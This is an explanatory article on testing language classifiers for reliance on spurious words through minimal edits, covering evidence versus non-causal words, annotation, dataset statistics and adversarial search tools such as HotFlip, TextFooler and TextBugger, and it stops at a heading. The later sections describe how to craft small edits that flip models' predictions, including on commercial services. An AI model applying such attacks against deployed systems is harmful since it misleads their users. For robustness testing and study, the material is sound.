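# Testing whether a language model depends on irrelevant words by making small edits to its input

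## What these tests ask and the terms they use

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict words. People use such models to answer questions, sort documents and write. A model can give the right answer because an irrelevant word in the input often appeared with that answer in the training data. To check for this with a small-edit test, a tester changes one character or word of the input, runs the model again and compares the two answers.

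A model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative reads "An excellent film from Spielberg" and correctly answers "positive". Either "excellent" or "Spielberg" could have led it to that answer. "Excellent" is an *evidence word*: it bears on the correct answer, and replacing it with "dreadful" would change that answer. "Spielberg" is a *non-causal word*. It may appear more often in positive reviews, since many of Steven Spielberg's films got good ones, but it does not make this review positive. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, fitted a simple classifier to film reviews and found that "spielberg" had a large positive weight, as did "enjoyable" and "masterpiece". "Seagal" (Steven Seagal, an actor known for martial-arts films) had a larger negative weight than "failure". Other papers call non-causal words like these spurious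 features, artifacts or shortcuts.

A model *relies* on a word if its output depends on that word, whether or not it should. To find out whether this one relies on "Spielberg", a tester could replace it with another director's name. This is a *meaning-preserving edit* because a careful reader would still call the review positive. The term is a little loose, since the sentence is now about someone else's film, but the edit only has to preserve the correct answer. Changing "excellent" to "dreadful" is a *label-changing edit*, a small edit that changes the correct answer ("label" is the usual word for one of a fixed set of answers). Either kind is a *minimal edit* if no smaller change, counted in characters, words or tokens, would do what the tester wants. *Tokens* are the units, often pieces of words, that software cuts text into before the model reads it, so a misspelt "Spielbrg" may reach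 the model as different tokens.

A *flip* is a change in the model's predicted label after an edit, and the *flip rate* is the share of inputs that flip under a given kind of edit. Harmless edits cause flips too. *perturber* (2026), which describes a software service for making small edits to inputs, shows twelve cases in which a model went from right to wrong after a change any user could make by accident, such as a typo or a doubled space. A separate model had rated every pair equivalent in meaning. These examples don't give a flip rate, but they show that if a film review's label flips when "Spielberg" is removed, the model may be reacting to the disturbance rather than to the loss of the name. The flip rate is therefore compared with the rate under a *matched baseline edit*, a harmless edit of the same size, such as swapping "film" for "movie".

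### Two senses of "causal"

A word is "non-causal" if it does not affect the correct answer, even if it affects the model's output. "Reliance" means that the word does affect the model's output. These tests look for reliance on non-causal words, which may be the case with "Spielberg".

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, suggest calling a factor's correlation with a label spurious if changing the factor would not change whether the label truly applies. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define a property of the model instead. The tester must choose some information Z that should not matter. Let X(z) be the text as it would have been had Z taken the value z, with all else fixed. They call a model f *counterfactually invariant* to Z if changing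 Z never changes its output, that is, if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for every pair of values z and z′. They point out that people's intuitions about what should happen in such a test come from how the true label behaves, while the definition concerns only the predicted label.

Counting words in a dataset doesn't show whether a word affects the sentiment of a sentence. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, built a toy grammar in which a food's name predicts a sentence's sentiment without affecting it. In the same grammar, negation can be equally common in positive and negative sentences, so "isn't" alone doesn't predict sentiment, even though deleting it from "isn't great" reverses the sentiment.

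Crossing the two senses gives four combinations.

| | The model's output depends on the word | The model's output does not depend on the word |
|---|---|---|
| The word ought to matter | Correct, provided the model also uses the rest of the sentence | Fault: the model misses evidence |
| The word ought not to matter | Fault: the model relies on a non-causal word | Correct |

The proviso in the first cell comes from *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022). Even a person needs the word "not" to judge many sentences, so a model should depend on it, but the model should not predict a negative label whenever "not" appears, regardless of context. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) goes further and counts every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious, even for a word like "amazing", because context can always reverse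 it.

Reducing one of these two faults can make the other worse. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied images of handwritten digits, where changing 20 pixels can turn a 3 into a 5. Models made robust to small changes still answered "3" after such an edit. One model was mathematically guaranteed to stay correct on 87% of test images under any change up to a set size, assuming that no such change alters the true digit. The researchers then made changes within that size that led people to read a different digit. The model agreed with people on 60% of the images altered by a program and 12% of those altered by a person. The result does not carry over directly to text, but it is a good reason not to aim for a model whose answer never changes.

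### The two kinds of test

Each fault needs its own test. A model fails the first kind of test if its answer flips after a meaning-preserving edit, and the second kind if its answer doesn't flip after a label-changing edit. Neither kind is much use alone. For example, a model that always answers "positive" has a flip rate of zero, so it passes every test of the first kind.

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, made both kinds part of CheckList, a method for testing language software. Their *invariance tests* apply edits that should leave the output alone. On Google's commercial sentiment service, as it stood in late 2019, switching place names in tweets about airlines failed this test 20.8% of the time, and switching people's names 15.1%. Their *directional tests* specify which way the output should move. Adding a phrase such as "You are lame." should not make a tweet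 more positive, but in 34.6% of cases the service's sentiment score rose by more than the 0.1 they allowed. (This is milder than a full label-changing test, since the label need not change.)

Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, ran both kinds of test on newer models with logic problems, using a solver to check whether each edit had changed the correct answer. Changing "to the right of" to "to the left of" in one clue changes the clue's meaning but sometimes leaves the solution the same. With edits that kept the answer, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model's overall accuracy on one set of problems barely changed, from 81.2% to 82.1% after a single edit. Yet its answers to 16% of the edited problems switched between right and wrong, with gains and losses mostly cancelling out. This flip rate does not count changes from one wrong answer to another. When the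 edit did change the correct answer, the same model still gave the old one for 28% of the problems, and Llama 3 8B did so for 42%. The models may have remembered the answer to the original problem, or the new problem may have been too hard, and these percentages don't show which explanation is right.

These tests assume that the tester is right about whether an edit changes the correct label. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, a 2021 survey, cites work in which a significant portion of supposedly harmless edits changed the correct label or left human raters in disagreement about it. If a model's prediction flips on one of those inputs, the new prediction may be correct.

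### The usual tasks, and what a flip is

Most studies use one of two tasks. In *sentiment classification*, the task in the film example, the model decides whether a text expresses a positive or a negative opinion, sometimes with "neutral" as a third choice. In *natural language inference* (NLI), the model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides how the hypothesis relates to the premise. If the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field", then "There are animals outdoors" follows from it (*entailment*), "The pets are sitting on a couch" conflicts with it (*contradiction*), and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" may or may not be true (*neutral*).

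For either task, a classifier outputs a probability for each label, and a rule turns the probabilities into an answer. The usual rule for two labels is a threshold at one half, and for three labels the rule picks the most probable one. A *flip* is a change in the answer. The *margin* is how far the model's score for its answer is above the score at which the answer would change.

Wang and Culotta's classifier is a logistic regression on word counts. Each word has a weight, the weights of the words in a review add up to a score s, and the probability of "positive" is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which passes one half as s passes zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "excellent" weighs 2.0, "Spielberg" 0.8 and the remaining words nothing. The review scores 2.8, a probability of 0.94. With an unknown director's name, of weight zero, it scores 2.0, a probability of 0.88. The answer doesn't flip, though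 the model relies on the name. If "slow" weighs −0.5, "A slow film from Spielberg" scores 0.3, a probability of 0.57, and is classified as positive. Replacing the name lowers the score to −0.5 and the probability to 0.38, so the answer flips to negative. The name contributed 0.8 in both reviews, but the second score started closer to zero. This is one reason to record the probabilities as well as the flips, which alone are weak evidence about a word.

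A weight like 0.8 can come straight from the training data. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, work with log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two labels' probabilities, which is what s is here. They assume that the model has learned the training data's probabilities exactly, and that the shortcut is independent of the relevant content once the label is fixed. Under those assumptions a shortcut with value v shifts the log-odds by

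λ(v) = log [ P(v | positive) / P(v | negative) ].

A director's name that is 2.2 times as common in positive training reviews as in negative ones adds log 2.2, or about 0.8, while a name equally common in both adds nothing.

Whether a change in probability counts as a flip depends partly on the cutoffs the tester chooses. For two of the models in CheckList, Ribeiro and colleagues counted any probability of "positive" between one third and two thirds as neutral. A drop from 0.70 to 0.65 flips the label from positive to neutral under that rule, but would leave it positive with a single cutoff at one half.

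### How the worry arose

In the 2010s, researchers built large NLI datasets by showing crowd workers a premise and asking them to write three hypotheses, one for each label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a basic text classifier on the hypotheses alone. The correct label depends on how the hypothesis relates to the premise, so this classifier should have done no better than always guessing the most common label. It scored 67% on the SNLI dataset, compared with 34% for guessing. On the two test sets of the MultiNLI dataset, it scored 54% and 52%, compared with about 35% for guessing.

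The workers' habits left patterns in the sentences they wrote. To contradict a premise quickly, people wrote "nobody", "no" or "never". To write something that followed from it, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". For a neutral sentence, they added a purpose or a cause. The word "cat" was associated with contradiction, probably because many of the photo captions used as premises were about dogs. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits, since the example with the two dogs comes from SNLI's own guidelines and uses the general words "animals" and "outdoors".

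Gururangan and colleagues also split the test data into examples the hypothesis-only classifier got right ("easy") and examples it got wrong ("hard"). The best of three full NLI models scored 93% on SNLI's easy examples and 73% on its hard ones. This suggests that the model relies on the telltale words but does not prove it, because the hard examples may also be harder in other ways.

Some newer datasets have the same problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that labels can also be predicted from the hypotheses alone when language models write them. By contrast, on *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, two Gemma models that saw only the hypotheses scored between 21 and 29, below the chance score of about 33. Shortcuts are also a concern outside NLI. Matton and colleagues list "prefer option A" and "agree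 with the user" among those that current models use.

In MultiNLI, the odds of contradiction are 2.86 times as high when "never" is present, but as Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) point out in *UNMASK*, this alone does not show whether a model trained on that data relies on the word. They tested ten suspected patterns by editing them out of the input and measuring how the model's probabilities changed. By this test, BERT relied on nine of the patterns and RoBERTa, a related model, relied on six. The training data alone could not have revealed this difference, because both models had the same training examples for the task.

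A full test goes in this order:

1. Choose a suspect word and decide from the task, before looking at any output, whether it ought to affect the answer.
2. Make the smallest edit that will do. Remove or replace a non-causal word while keeping the correct answer, or change an evidence word so that the correct answer changes.
3. Check the edit. Ravuru and Srivastava had one language model write each edit and another judge whether the meaning had survived, while a fixed rule confirmed that the suspect pattern was gone.
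4. Run the model on the original and the edited input, and record the labels and the probabilities.
5. Make matched baseline edits to the same inputs and run those as well.
6. Compare the flip rates and the shifts in probability.
7. Decide whether the difference supports only the claim that the model reacts to the edit, or also the stronger claim that it reacts because of the word.

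## Deciding which words ought to affect the answer

Testers first decide which words are evidence. This is easy for "excellent" and "Spielberg", but hard enough for "not" that researchers have published conflicting answers. Testers can decide for themselves, ask readers to mark the evidence, or look for patterns in labelled text.

### Asking readers to mark the evidence

The most direct way to decide which words ought to affect the answer is to show people a text with its correct label and ask them to highlight the words that support it. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) brought together seven datasets with such highlights, including film reviews, NLI pairs from SNLI and reports of medical trials. Readers mostly agreed on the six datasets where the researchers measured agreement. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.62 for yes/no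 questions about Wikipedia passages to 0.85 for fact-checking, with film reviews at 0.71. These figures slightly overstate agreement because, on several datasets, the researchers compared each reader with a majority vote that included that reader's own marks. The 0.85 also comes from only 24 documents.

A word that readers left unmarked may still be relevant, because they may have highlighted just enough to justify the label rather than all the evidence. DeYoung and colleagues found that the original highlights in one set of film reviews covered about 7% of the text. When readers had to mark everything relevant in a set of 50 reviews, the highlights covered 19%. A tester who picks an unmarked word from the original set could therefore easily pick one that is evidence.

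Annotation instructions can also leave relevant words unmarked. In the SNLI data, annotators were allowed to highlight words only in the hypothesis when the label was neutral. So the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" has no marked words when the hypothesis is "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", although changing "running" to "sleeping" in the premise would change the answer. Thorough marking also takes about five minutes for a film review, and takes 31 minutes and costs $13 for a medical article.

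Readers who agree on a label may still mark different words. In the two datasets of offensive online posts used in *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026), agreement on the marked words was 0.49 in English and 0.62 in Portuguese (Krippendorff's alpha, which has a similar scale to kappa). Researchers usually keep the words that most readers marked, which hides the disagreement. Muscato and colleagues also tried keeping every word that any reader marked, and giving each word a graded score. For a small-edit test, it makes sense to choose evidence words from those most readers marked and non-causal words from those nobody marked.

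### Deciding without readers

Many researchers use their own judgement. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, decided that "honestly" should not affect a restaurant review's star rating. They removed the word from their data, then added it to every five-star review, to no one-star reviews and to a rising share of those in between. A BERT model trained on the result scored 63% on new reviews with the same pattern and 36% when they reversed the pattern. The word can't have influenced the ratings, because they existed before the researchers inserted it, but this design only works for words the researchers plant.

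A list of suspect words also misses shortcuts that are not single words. Zhou and colleagues planted several of these, including formal language and Hemingway's writing style. In one experiment, the task was to predict a beer's palate rating, and they attached an aroma review with the same rating to each palate review. BERT's accuracy was 91% with that pairing and 70% after they mismatched the ratings. "Incredible smell" is good evidence about aroma but none about palate, so the tester has to judge whether words are relevant to the particular question.

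Published word lists don't solve the problem either. Wang and Culotta tried lists of positive and negative words and found that the lists lacked "typo", which is a complaint in a review of an e-book. They also point out that "joke" is praise in a sentence about someone who tells funny jokes, and criticism in "This movie is a joke".

Researchers disagree about what makes a pattern "spurious". Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, began with 65 papers and found that very few used a formal causal definition. Researchers instead considered whether a pattern was relevant to the task, would hold in new data, would be used by a person, or would cause harm if used. These criteria can conflict. Someone who knows Spielberg's films might well expect a good review, so his name could count as something a person would use, even though it is irrelevant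 to what this review says. For a small-edit test, the useful question is whether changing the word would change the correct answer.

### Looking for suspect words in the data

Statistics can at least produce a list of candidates. Gardner and colleagues test each word in SNLI by taking the n times it occurs and finding the share p̂ that come with a given label. If the word carried no information, this share would be close to p₀ = 1/3, since SNLI has three equally common labels. They compute

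z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n).

Because there are 28,000 words to test, the threshold is strict, at a z of about 5. In an invented example, a word that occurs 10,000 times, 36% of them neutral, has a z of 5.7 and passes. A word that occurs 20 times, 60% of them neutral, has a z of only 2.5 and fails. The test therefore picks up common words that only slightly favour one label, which would rank low by p̂ alone. The two highest-scoring words for the neutral label were "for" and "to", probably because crowd workers wrote neutral sentences by adding a purpose.

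Models learn these slight associations between words and labels. Gardner and colleagues trained a model on SNLI and then gave it one-word inputs. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z for that label with the 50 lowest. The model gave the label an average probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the high-scoring words than for the low-scoring ones. Gardner and colleagues warn that one-word inputs are very unnatural, so the model may treat the same words differently in a sentence.

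The test finds words that correlate with a label, but it can't distinguish those that are evidence for the label from those that merely occur alongside it. In film reviews, for example, "amazing" would rank near the top, as it should, because it expresses the reviewer's opinion.

### Wang and Culotta's matching method

Wang and Culotta tried to automate that separation. They call a word "genuine" if, all else being equal, one would expect it to help determine the label, and "spurious" otherwise. Ideally, one would replace each word in many sentences and ask people whether the label changes, but this takes too much work, so they looked for pairs of existing sentences that come close to such a replacement.

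1. Train a simple classifier and take the words with the largest positive or negative weights. For film reviews this gave 366 words.
2. For each sentence s containing a word w, remove w and keep up to five words on either side. Convert this context into a list of numbers with BERT, so that similar contexts get similar numbers.
3. Among the sentences without w, find the one with the most similar context, s*.
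4. Subtract the labels, with positive as 1 and negative as −1, and average over the N sentences that contain w:

τ(w) = (1/N) Σ (y(s) − y(s*)).

5. Label some of the words as genuine or spurious by hand, and train a second classifier to predict these labels from τ(w), the similarity of the matches and a few related measurements.

For example, "it's refreshing to see a movie that" comes from a positive sentence, while its match, "it's rare to see a movie that", comes from a negative one. The difference between their labels is 2, which suggests that "refreshing" matters. The match for "smoothly under the direction of spielberg" is "it works under the direction of kevin". Both come from positive sentences, so the difference is 0.

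Two annotators labelled the words and agreed on 96% of them. The scores below are areas under the ROC curve, which give the chance that the classifier ranks a random genuine word and a random spurious word in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Sentences from | Number of sentences | Words labelled spurious / genuine | Score, trained on the same dataset | Score, trained on the related dataset |
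|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 10,662 | 90 / 174 | 0.776 | 0.741 |
| Kindle book reviews | 20,232 | 119 / 100 | 0.657 | 0.699 |
| Wikipedia comments (toxic or not) | 15,216 | 40 / 73 | 0.823 | 0.726 |
| Tweets (toxic or not) | 6,774 | 72 / 45 | 0.686 | 0.744 |

The last column shows that labels from one dataset are useful on another of the same type, which saves work. In the film-review classifier, the average similarity of a word's matches had a weight of 1.3, while τ had a weight of only 0.8. These weights are comparable because Wang and Culotta put all the measurements on the same scale. Match quality mattered so much partly because we can learn little about a word from a poor match. For example, the match for "charting the rise of hip-hop culture in general" was "hip-hop has a history, and it's a metaphor". The two differ in nearly every word, so any of those words could have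 caused a difference in label.

Match quality is also some evidence of whether a word is genuine. If "refreshing" really makes a sentence positive, there should be a very similar sentence without it that is negative. Wang and Culotta found that genuine words tended to have closer matches than spurious words, even when their τ was about the same. They don't fully explain this. One plausible reason, though only a guess, is that words of praise and blame fit into stock phrases that recur across reviews, while names and topics appear with details of one film.

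The method is best used to make a shortlist, because scores of 0.66 to 0.82 are too low for a tester to accept the sorting unchecked. Wang and Culotta trace many of the errors to rare words without good matches. The method also needs human labels to learn from, and it classifies each word only once for the whole dataset, even though "joke" can be praise in one sentence and criticism in another.

### Should a single word predict the label at all?

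Gardner and colleagues would reject dividing words into genuine and spurious ones. They define a *competency problem* as a task in which every label is equally likely given any single word, and argue that language understanding should be tested on such tasks. They accept that "amazing" is a useful clue if the only goal is to sort film reviews, but a model that uses it can get the right answer without working out what the sentence means.

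They also show why real data never looks like this. Suppose a writer discards a negative example containing "amazing" with probability r and tries again. The share of "amazing" examples that are positive is then 1/(2 − r), which is one half when r is 0 and two thirds when r is 0.5. Collecting more data in the same way leaves the share at two thirds and only makes the bias easier to detect.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, reply that balancing single words would not be enough. Suppose a training set labels "very good" and "not bad" as positive, and "very bad" and "not good" as negative. Each of the four words appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still memorise the pairs, and it will then get "not very good" wrong because it contains "very good". (*Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) likewise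 notes that Gardner and colleagues' test covers only individual features, and uses pairs of words as well.) Balancing the pairs too, then the triples and so on, would eventually leave nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky add that some correlations are worth learning, such as that people are usually happy to receive a gift.

I find the objection convincing as far as testing goes: a criterion that makes every predictive word suspect can't help a tester choose one.

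Eisenstein's toy grammar illustrates a distinction that the criterion leaves out. A word may carry no information about the label, or changing the word may leave the label unchanged, and neither condition implies the other. In the grammar, the food's name predicts the sentiment without affecting it, and a number α sets the strength of that correlation. The chance that a sentence about pizza is positive is (1 + α)/2, which is 75% when α is 0.5.

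Negation can change a sentence's label without predicting the label by itself, if it is equally common in positive and negative sentences, say 10% of each. But "great" then appears in "is great" nine times as often as in "isn't great", so it predicts a positive label. For "great" to carry no information about the label, people would have to write "isn't great" as often as "is great", which is unlikely in real reviews.

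Eisenstein concludes that the correlations to worry about are those in which a word predicts the label but changing the word would not change the correct label. Counting how often the word and label occur together can show that the word predicts the label, but judging the effect of changing it requires knowledge of the task.

### Necessary words, sufficient words and "not"

Joshi and colleagues replace the single question "is this word spurious?" with two. Write X for the word in some position, C for the rest of the text, and Y(X = x) for the correct label if that word were x. The *probability of necessity* is the chance that replacing the word would change the label:

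PN = P( Y(X ≠ x) ≠ y | X = x, C = c, Y = y ).

The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that putting the word into a text without it would produce the label:

PS = P( Y(X = x) = y | X ≠ x, C = c, Y ≠ y ).

A director's name has low necessity and low sufficiency, and Joshi and colleagues call such features irrelevant. The word "not" has high necessity but low sufficiency. To estimate necessity, they had a language model replace features in 20 NLI examples and then labelled the edited examples themselves. They got 0.8 for negation and 0 for punctuation, which is a large gap, though the sample is tiny.

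The word "not" shows why the choice of definition matters. It is correlated with the contradiction label in SNLI, and *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that this correlation is absent from text written under more natural conditions. A statistical search will therefore flag "not", and Gardner and colleagues would call the correlation spurious. But for the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" and the hypothesis "The differential will not grow", the correct answer is contradiction, and deleting "not" changes it. Requiring the same answer after the deletion would therefore reward models that get one of the two versions wrong. Ravuru and Srivastava, whose system prompts a language model to propose patterns that are not logically necessary, count negation among the shortcuts. This fits the example only if the edit rewords the sentence and keeps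 its meaning.

To test whether a model answers "contradiction" whenever it sees "not", one has to keep "not" and change other words until the correct answer is different. The new words can make the example harder in other ways. Joshi and colleagues found this problem with another necessary feature, word overlap between premise and hypothesis. On high-overlap pairs where the hypothesis did not follow from the premise, RoBERTa-large scored 56% on one test set and 94% on another. The harder set used constructions that were rare in the training data, so overlap alone may not explain the low score.

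Whether a word should affect the answer has to be judged for a particular edit to a particular text. If the premise is "The woman was happy" and the hypothesis is 'The woman angrily remarked "This will not work!"', the contradiction comes from "angrily", so deleting "not" does not change the correct answer. Even a film title can be evidence of a reviewer's opinion, as in "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic".

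### Writing the judgement down

Before running the model, the tester should write down for each edit whether the correct answer ought to change, and to what. Otherwise it is too easy to look at a flip and then decide that the word was irrelevant. Several readers should make the same judgement independently, without seeing the model's answers. A record might look like this, with invented votes:

| Text | Edit | Correct answer after the edit | Readers who agree |
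|---|---|---|---|
| "An excellent film from Spielberg" | "Spielberg" to "Kevin" | Still positive | 5 of 5 |
| "An excellent film from Spielberg" | "excellent" to "dreadful" | Changes to negative | 5 of 5 |
| "The differential will not grow" | delete "not" | Changes to entailment | 4 of 5 |
| 'The woman angrily remarked "This will not work!"' | delete "not" | Still contradiction | 3 of 5 |

The list should include edits that change the correct label and edits that leave it the same. Gardner and colleagues recommend that edits to any given word change the label about half the time. In a set of film reviews where every edit reversed the label, the edited reviews had about as many words correlated with a label as the originals. For example, if an editor makes a positive review that mentions Spielberg negative, the name stays and now appears in a review labelled negative.

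Disagreement between readers is common enough to affect the results. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, had five people label each of 225 SNLI pairs, all originally labelled neutral, and all five agreed on only 105. The researchers chose pairs whose labels might change when a photo replaced the premise, so disagreement may be less common elsewhere. Asking one reader how sure they are can't replace asking several, because average confidence was still 4.7 out of 6 on pairs that split three to two, compared with 5.4 on the unanimous ones.

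Asking readers for their reasons also helps, since *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) found that labels alone were not enough to recover how individual annotators had reasoned. Two readers may both answer "neutral" while relying on different words, and an edit to one of those words could lead them to different answers. If readers split three to two on an edited text, a model that switches to the minority's answer is not clearly wrong, so the tester should report such cases separately from unanimous ones.

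## Finding the smallest spelling or word change that flips a prediction

After a tester decides which words should matter, a program can search for a small edit that flips the model's answer. Researchers built many of these programs between 2017 and 2020. They call the search an *adversarial attack* and an edited text that flips the answer an *adversarial example*. They tested the programs on BERT and on two older kinds of neural network, LSTMs and convolutional networks, so the success rates below don't describe current chatbots.

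### The search step by step

Most of the programs follow roughly the same recipe. Write F(X) for the probability that the model gives its original label on text X.

1. Delete each word w in turn and record how far the probability falls, F(X) − F(X without w). This is the word's *deletion score*.
2. Take the word with the highest score.
3. List candidate edits to it. For "excellent", the program could swap two letters ("excelletn"), substitute one ("excellemt"), insert one ("excelllent"), delete one ("excelent"), use look-alike characters ("exce11ent") or use a synonym ("superb").
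4. Discard candidates that change the meaning too much.
5. Run the model on the rest and keep the edit that lowers the probability most.
6. Stop if the label has flipped. Otherwise move to the word with the next-highest score, and give up when the edit budget (the largest number of changes the tester allows) runs out.

With the invented weights from the first section, the classifier gives "A slow film from Spielberg" a 0.57 probability of being positive. Deleting "Spielberg" lowers this to 0.38, a deletion score of about 0.2. Deleting "slow" raises it to 0.69, a score of −0.12. The search therefore starts with "Spielberg". Swapping two letters to get "Speilberg" flips the label in one edit, because the classifier doesn't recognise the misspelled word and gives it a weight of zero.

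In "An excellent film from Spielberg", however, "excellent" has a deletion score of 0.25 and "Spielberg" only 0.06, so the search starts with the evidence word. The search selects words by how much they affect the prediction, whether or not they should affect it. To test non-causal words, a tester should limit step 2 to words that readers have already judged irrelevant.

Deletion scores can also be too low when two words support the same prediction. Suppose a review contains "excellent" and "superb", each with a weight of 2.0. The probability of "positive" is 0.98, and deleting either word lowers it only to 0.88, so each word scores only 0.10. Deleting both lowers it to 0.5. Measuring the fall in log-odds instead of probability solves the problem for this simple classifier, but not for every neural network.

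### HotFlip's shortcut

Running the model again for every candidate edit is slow. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used the model's internal calculations to estimate the effect of every possible one-character change at once. The classifier received each character as a list of numbers, one for every character in the alphabet, with a 1 for the character that was there and 0 for all the others.

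The *loss* J is a number that rises as the model gives the correct label less probability. Its *gradient* contains, for each entry in these lists, the rate at which J would change if that entry increased slightly. Replacing character a with character b lowers a's entry from 1 to 0 and raises b's from 0 to 1. The estimated change in loss is therefore

∂J/∂x(b) − ∂J/∂x(a),

where both entries belong to the position being edited. The program picks the position and new character with the largest difference. In a 200-character text with a 70-character alphabet, trying every change would take almost 14,000 runs of the model. HotFlip needs one run forwards and one backwards. The estimate is rough, since a gradient describes tiny changes and replacing a character is a large one, so the program still has to run the model on the edited text to see whether the label flips.

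The best-known example comes from a classifier that sorted news into World, Sports, Business and Science/Technology. It gave World a probability of 57% for an item about Soweto, a South African township, marking its 100th birthday "in a mood of optimism". After HotFlip changed "mood" to "mooP", the classifier gave Science/Technology a probability of 95%. In another item, changing "opposition" to "oBposition" changed the prediction from World, at 75%, to Business, at 94%.

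Most flips took more than one character. The program could change up to 10% of the characters, and at each step it kept the ten most promising combinations of edits. It changed 4.18% of the characters on average, which would be about eight in a 200-character item. Crowd workers' median accuracy fell only slightly, from 87.49% on the original items to 85.71% on the edited ones. The "mood" example still doesn't show that the classifier relied on "mood", because the edit also introduced a strange new string.

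Ebrahimi and colleagues also tried replacing whole words in film reviews. Each new word had to be similar in meaning to the old one and the same part of speech, and they left common function words alone. One or two replacements flipped the label of only 41 reviews, 2% of those the classifier had got right. One was a scathing review that called "Enigma" a "good" name for such an obtuse film. Changing "good" to "terrific" flipped the label to positive, although the word praised only the name.

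### DeepWordBug, TextBugger and TextFooler

These three programs can work from a model's output probabilities alone, which is useful because testers often can't see inside the model. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepWordBug and compared several ways of scoring words. The simplest replaces a word with a marker for "unknown word" and records the change in the prediction. Another compares the prediction for the text up to and including the word with the prediction for the text that stops just before it. A third compares the prediction for the text from the word onward with the prediction for the text that starts just after it. A combined score adds the second and third scores.

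DeepWordBug then swaps, substitutes, deletes or inserts letters in the top-scoring words. It continues until the edit budget runs out, without checking whether the label has already flipped, so it doesn't look for the smallest edit. On Amazon reviews averaging 83 words, with a budget of 30 edits, it cut an LSTM's accuracy from 95.5% to 40.7% when it used the unknown-word score to choose words. Misspelling randomly chosen words under the same budget cut accuracy only to 93.9%, so most of the drop came from the choice of words. The type of misspelling made little difference, because the LSTM treated nearly all misspelt words as the same unknown word.

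When gradients are available, *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) uses them to choose which words to edit. Otherwise it finds the sentences that most support the model's answer, then computes deletion scores for the words in them. It tries five edits to each word. For "foolish", these are an inserted space ("f oolish"), a missing letter ("folish"), two swapped letters ("fooilsh"), a look-alike character or neighbouring key ("fo0lish") and a word of similar meaning ("silly"). It keeps the edit that lowers the model's confidence most, and stops when the label flips or the text differs too much from the original.

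TextBugger's targets included Amazon's commercial sentiment service, which rated a review of a Jodie Foster film 100% negative. After TextBugger altered "Unfortunately", "terrible" and "weak", the service rated the review 89% positive. The new rating is wrong, because people can still read the misspelt words. But "terrible" and "weak" are evidence that the review is negative, and the service most likely no longer recognised them, so the flip is little evidence that it relies on irrelevant words.

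*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) presents TextFooler, a program that changes words only by replacing them with synonyms. It ranks words by deletion score, with a bonus if deleting the word flips the label, and skips function words such as "the". For each remaining word, it collects up to 50 near-synonyms, keeps those that are the same part of speech, and drops any that make the sentence too different from the original. If several candidates flip the label, it chooses the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original, even if another lowers the probability of the original label more.

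On one-sentence film reviews, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. It replaced 16.7% of the words, or about three in an average 20-word review, and ran the model 166 times per review. On longer reviews, averaging 215 words, replacing 6.1% of the words cut accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6%.

### How close these searches come to the smallest edit

A program that edits one word at a time can miss a smaller set of edits that also flips the prediction. If it flips a label with three replacements, the minimum is at most three but could be one or two. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, point out that finding the true minimum is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every long text. Their search keeps several partly edited texts at each step, as HotFlip does. On long film reviews, it flipped BERT's answer by replacing an average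 of 2.87% of the words, while TextFooler's search replaced 8.47% using the same synonyms.

If the number of replacements is small and fixed, a program can try every combination. Yang and colleagues did this for 200 texts from each dataset, using a short list of synonyms for each word. The table shows the share of texts for which at least one combination made BERT answer wrongly.

| Words replaced, at most | One-sentence film reviews | Long film reviews | SNLI pairs |
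|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 12.7% | 71.4% |
| 2 | 40.0% | 25.9% | 88.0% |
| 3 | 56.5% | 38.5% | 92.4% |
| 4 | 67.5% | too slow to check | 93.6% |

These figures are more informative than a search's success rate because they also establish that the other texts have no such flip. For 80% of the one-sentence reviews, for example, no single replacement from the lists flips the label, though a longer list could contain a synonym that does.

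Yang and colleagues also replaced words at random, changing up to a quarter of the words in each text and sampling 5,000 combinations. Their search could flip BERT's answer on 89.9% of long film reviews, but for 90.66% of the reviews, more than nine in ten random combinations left the answer correct. Some combination of replacements flips the answer for most reviews, but such combinations are rare, so a search's success rate is a poor guide to how often ordinary rewording would change the answer.

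### How much one word can do

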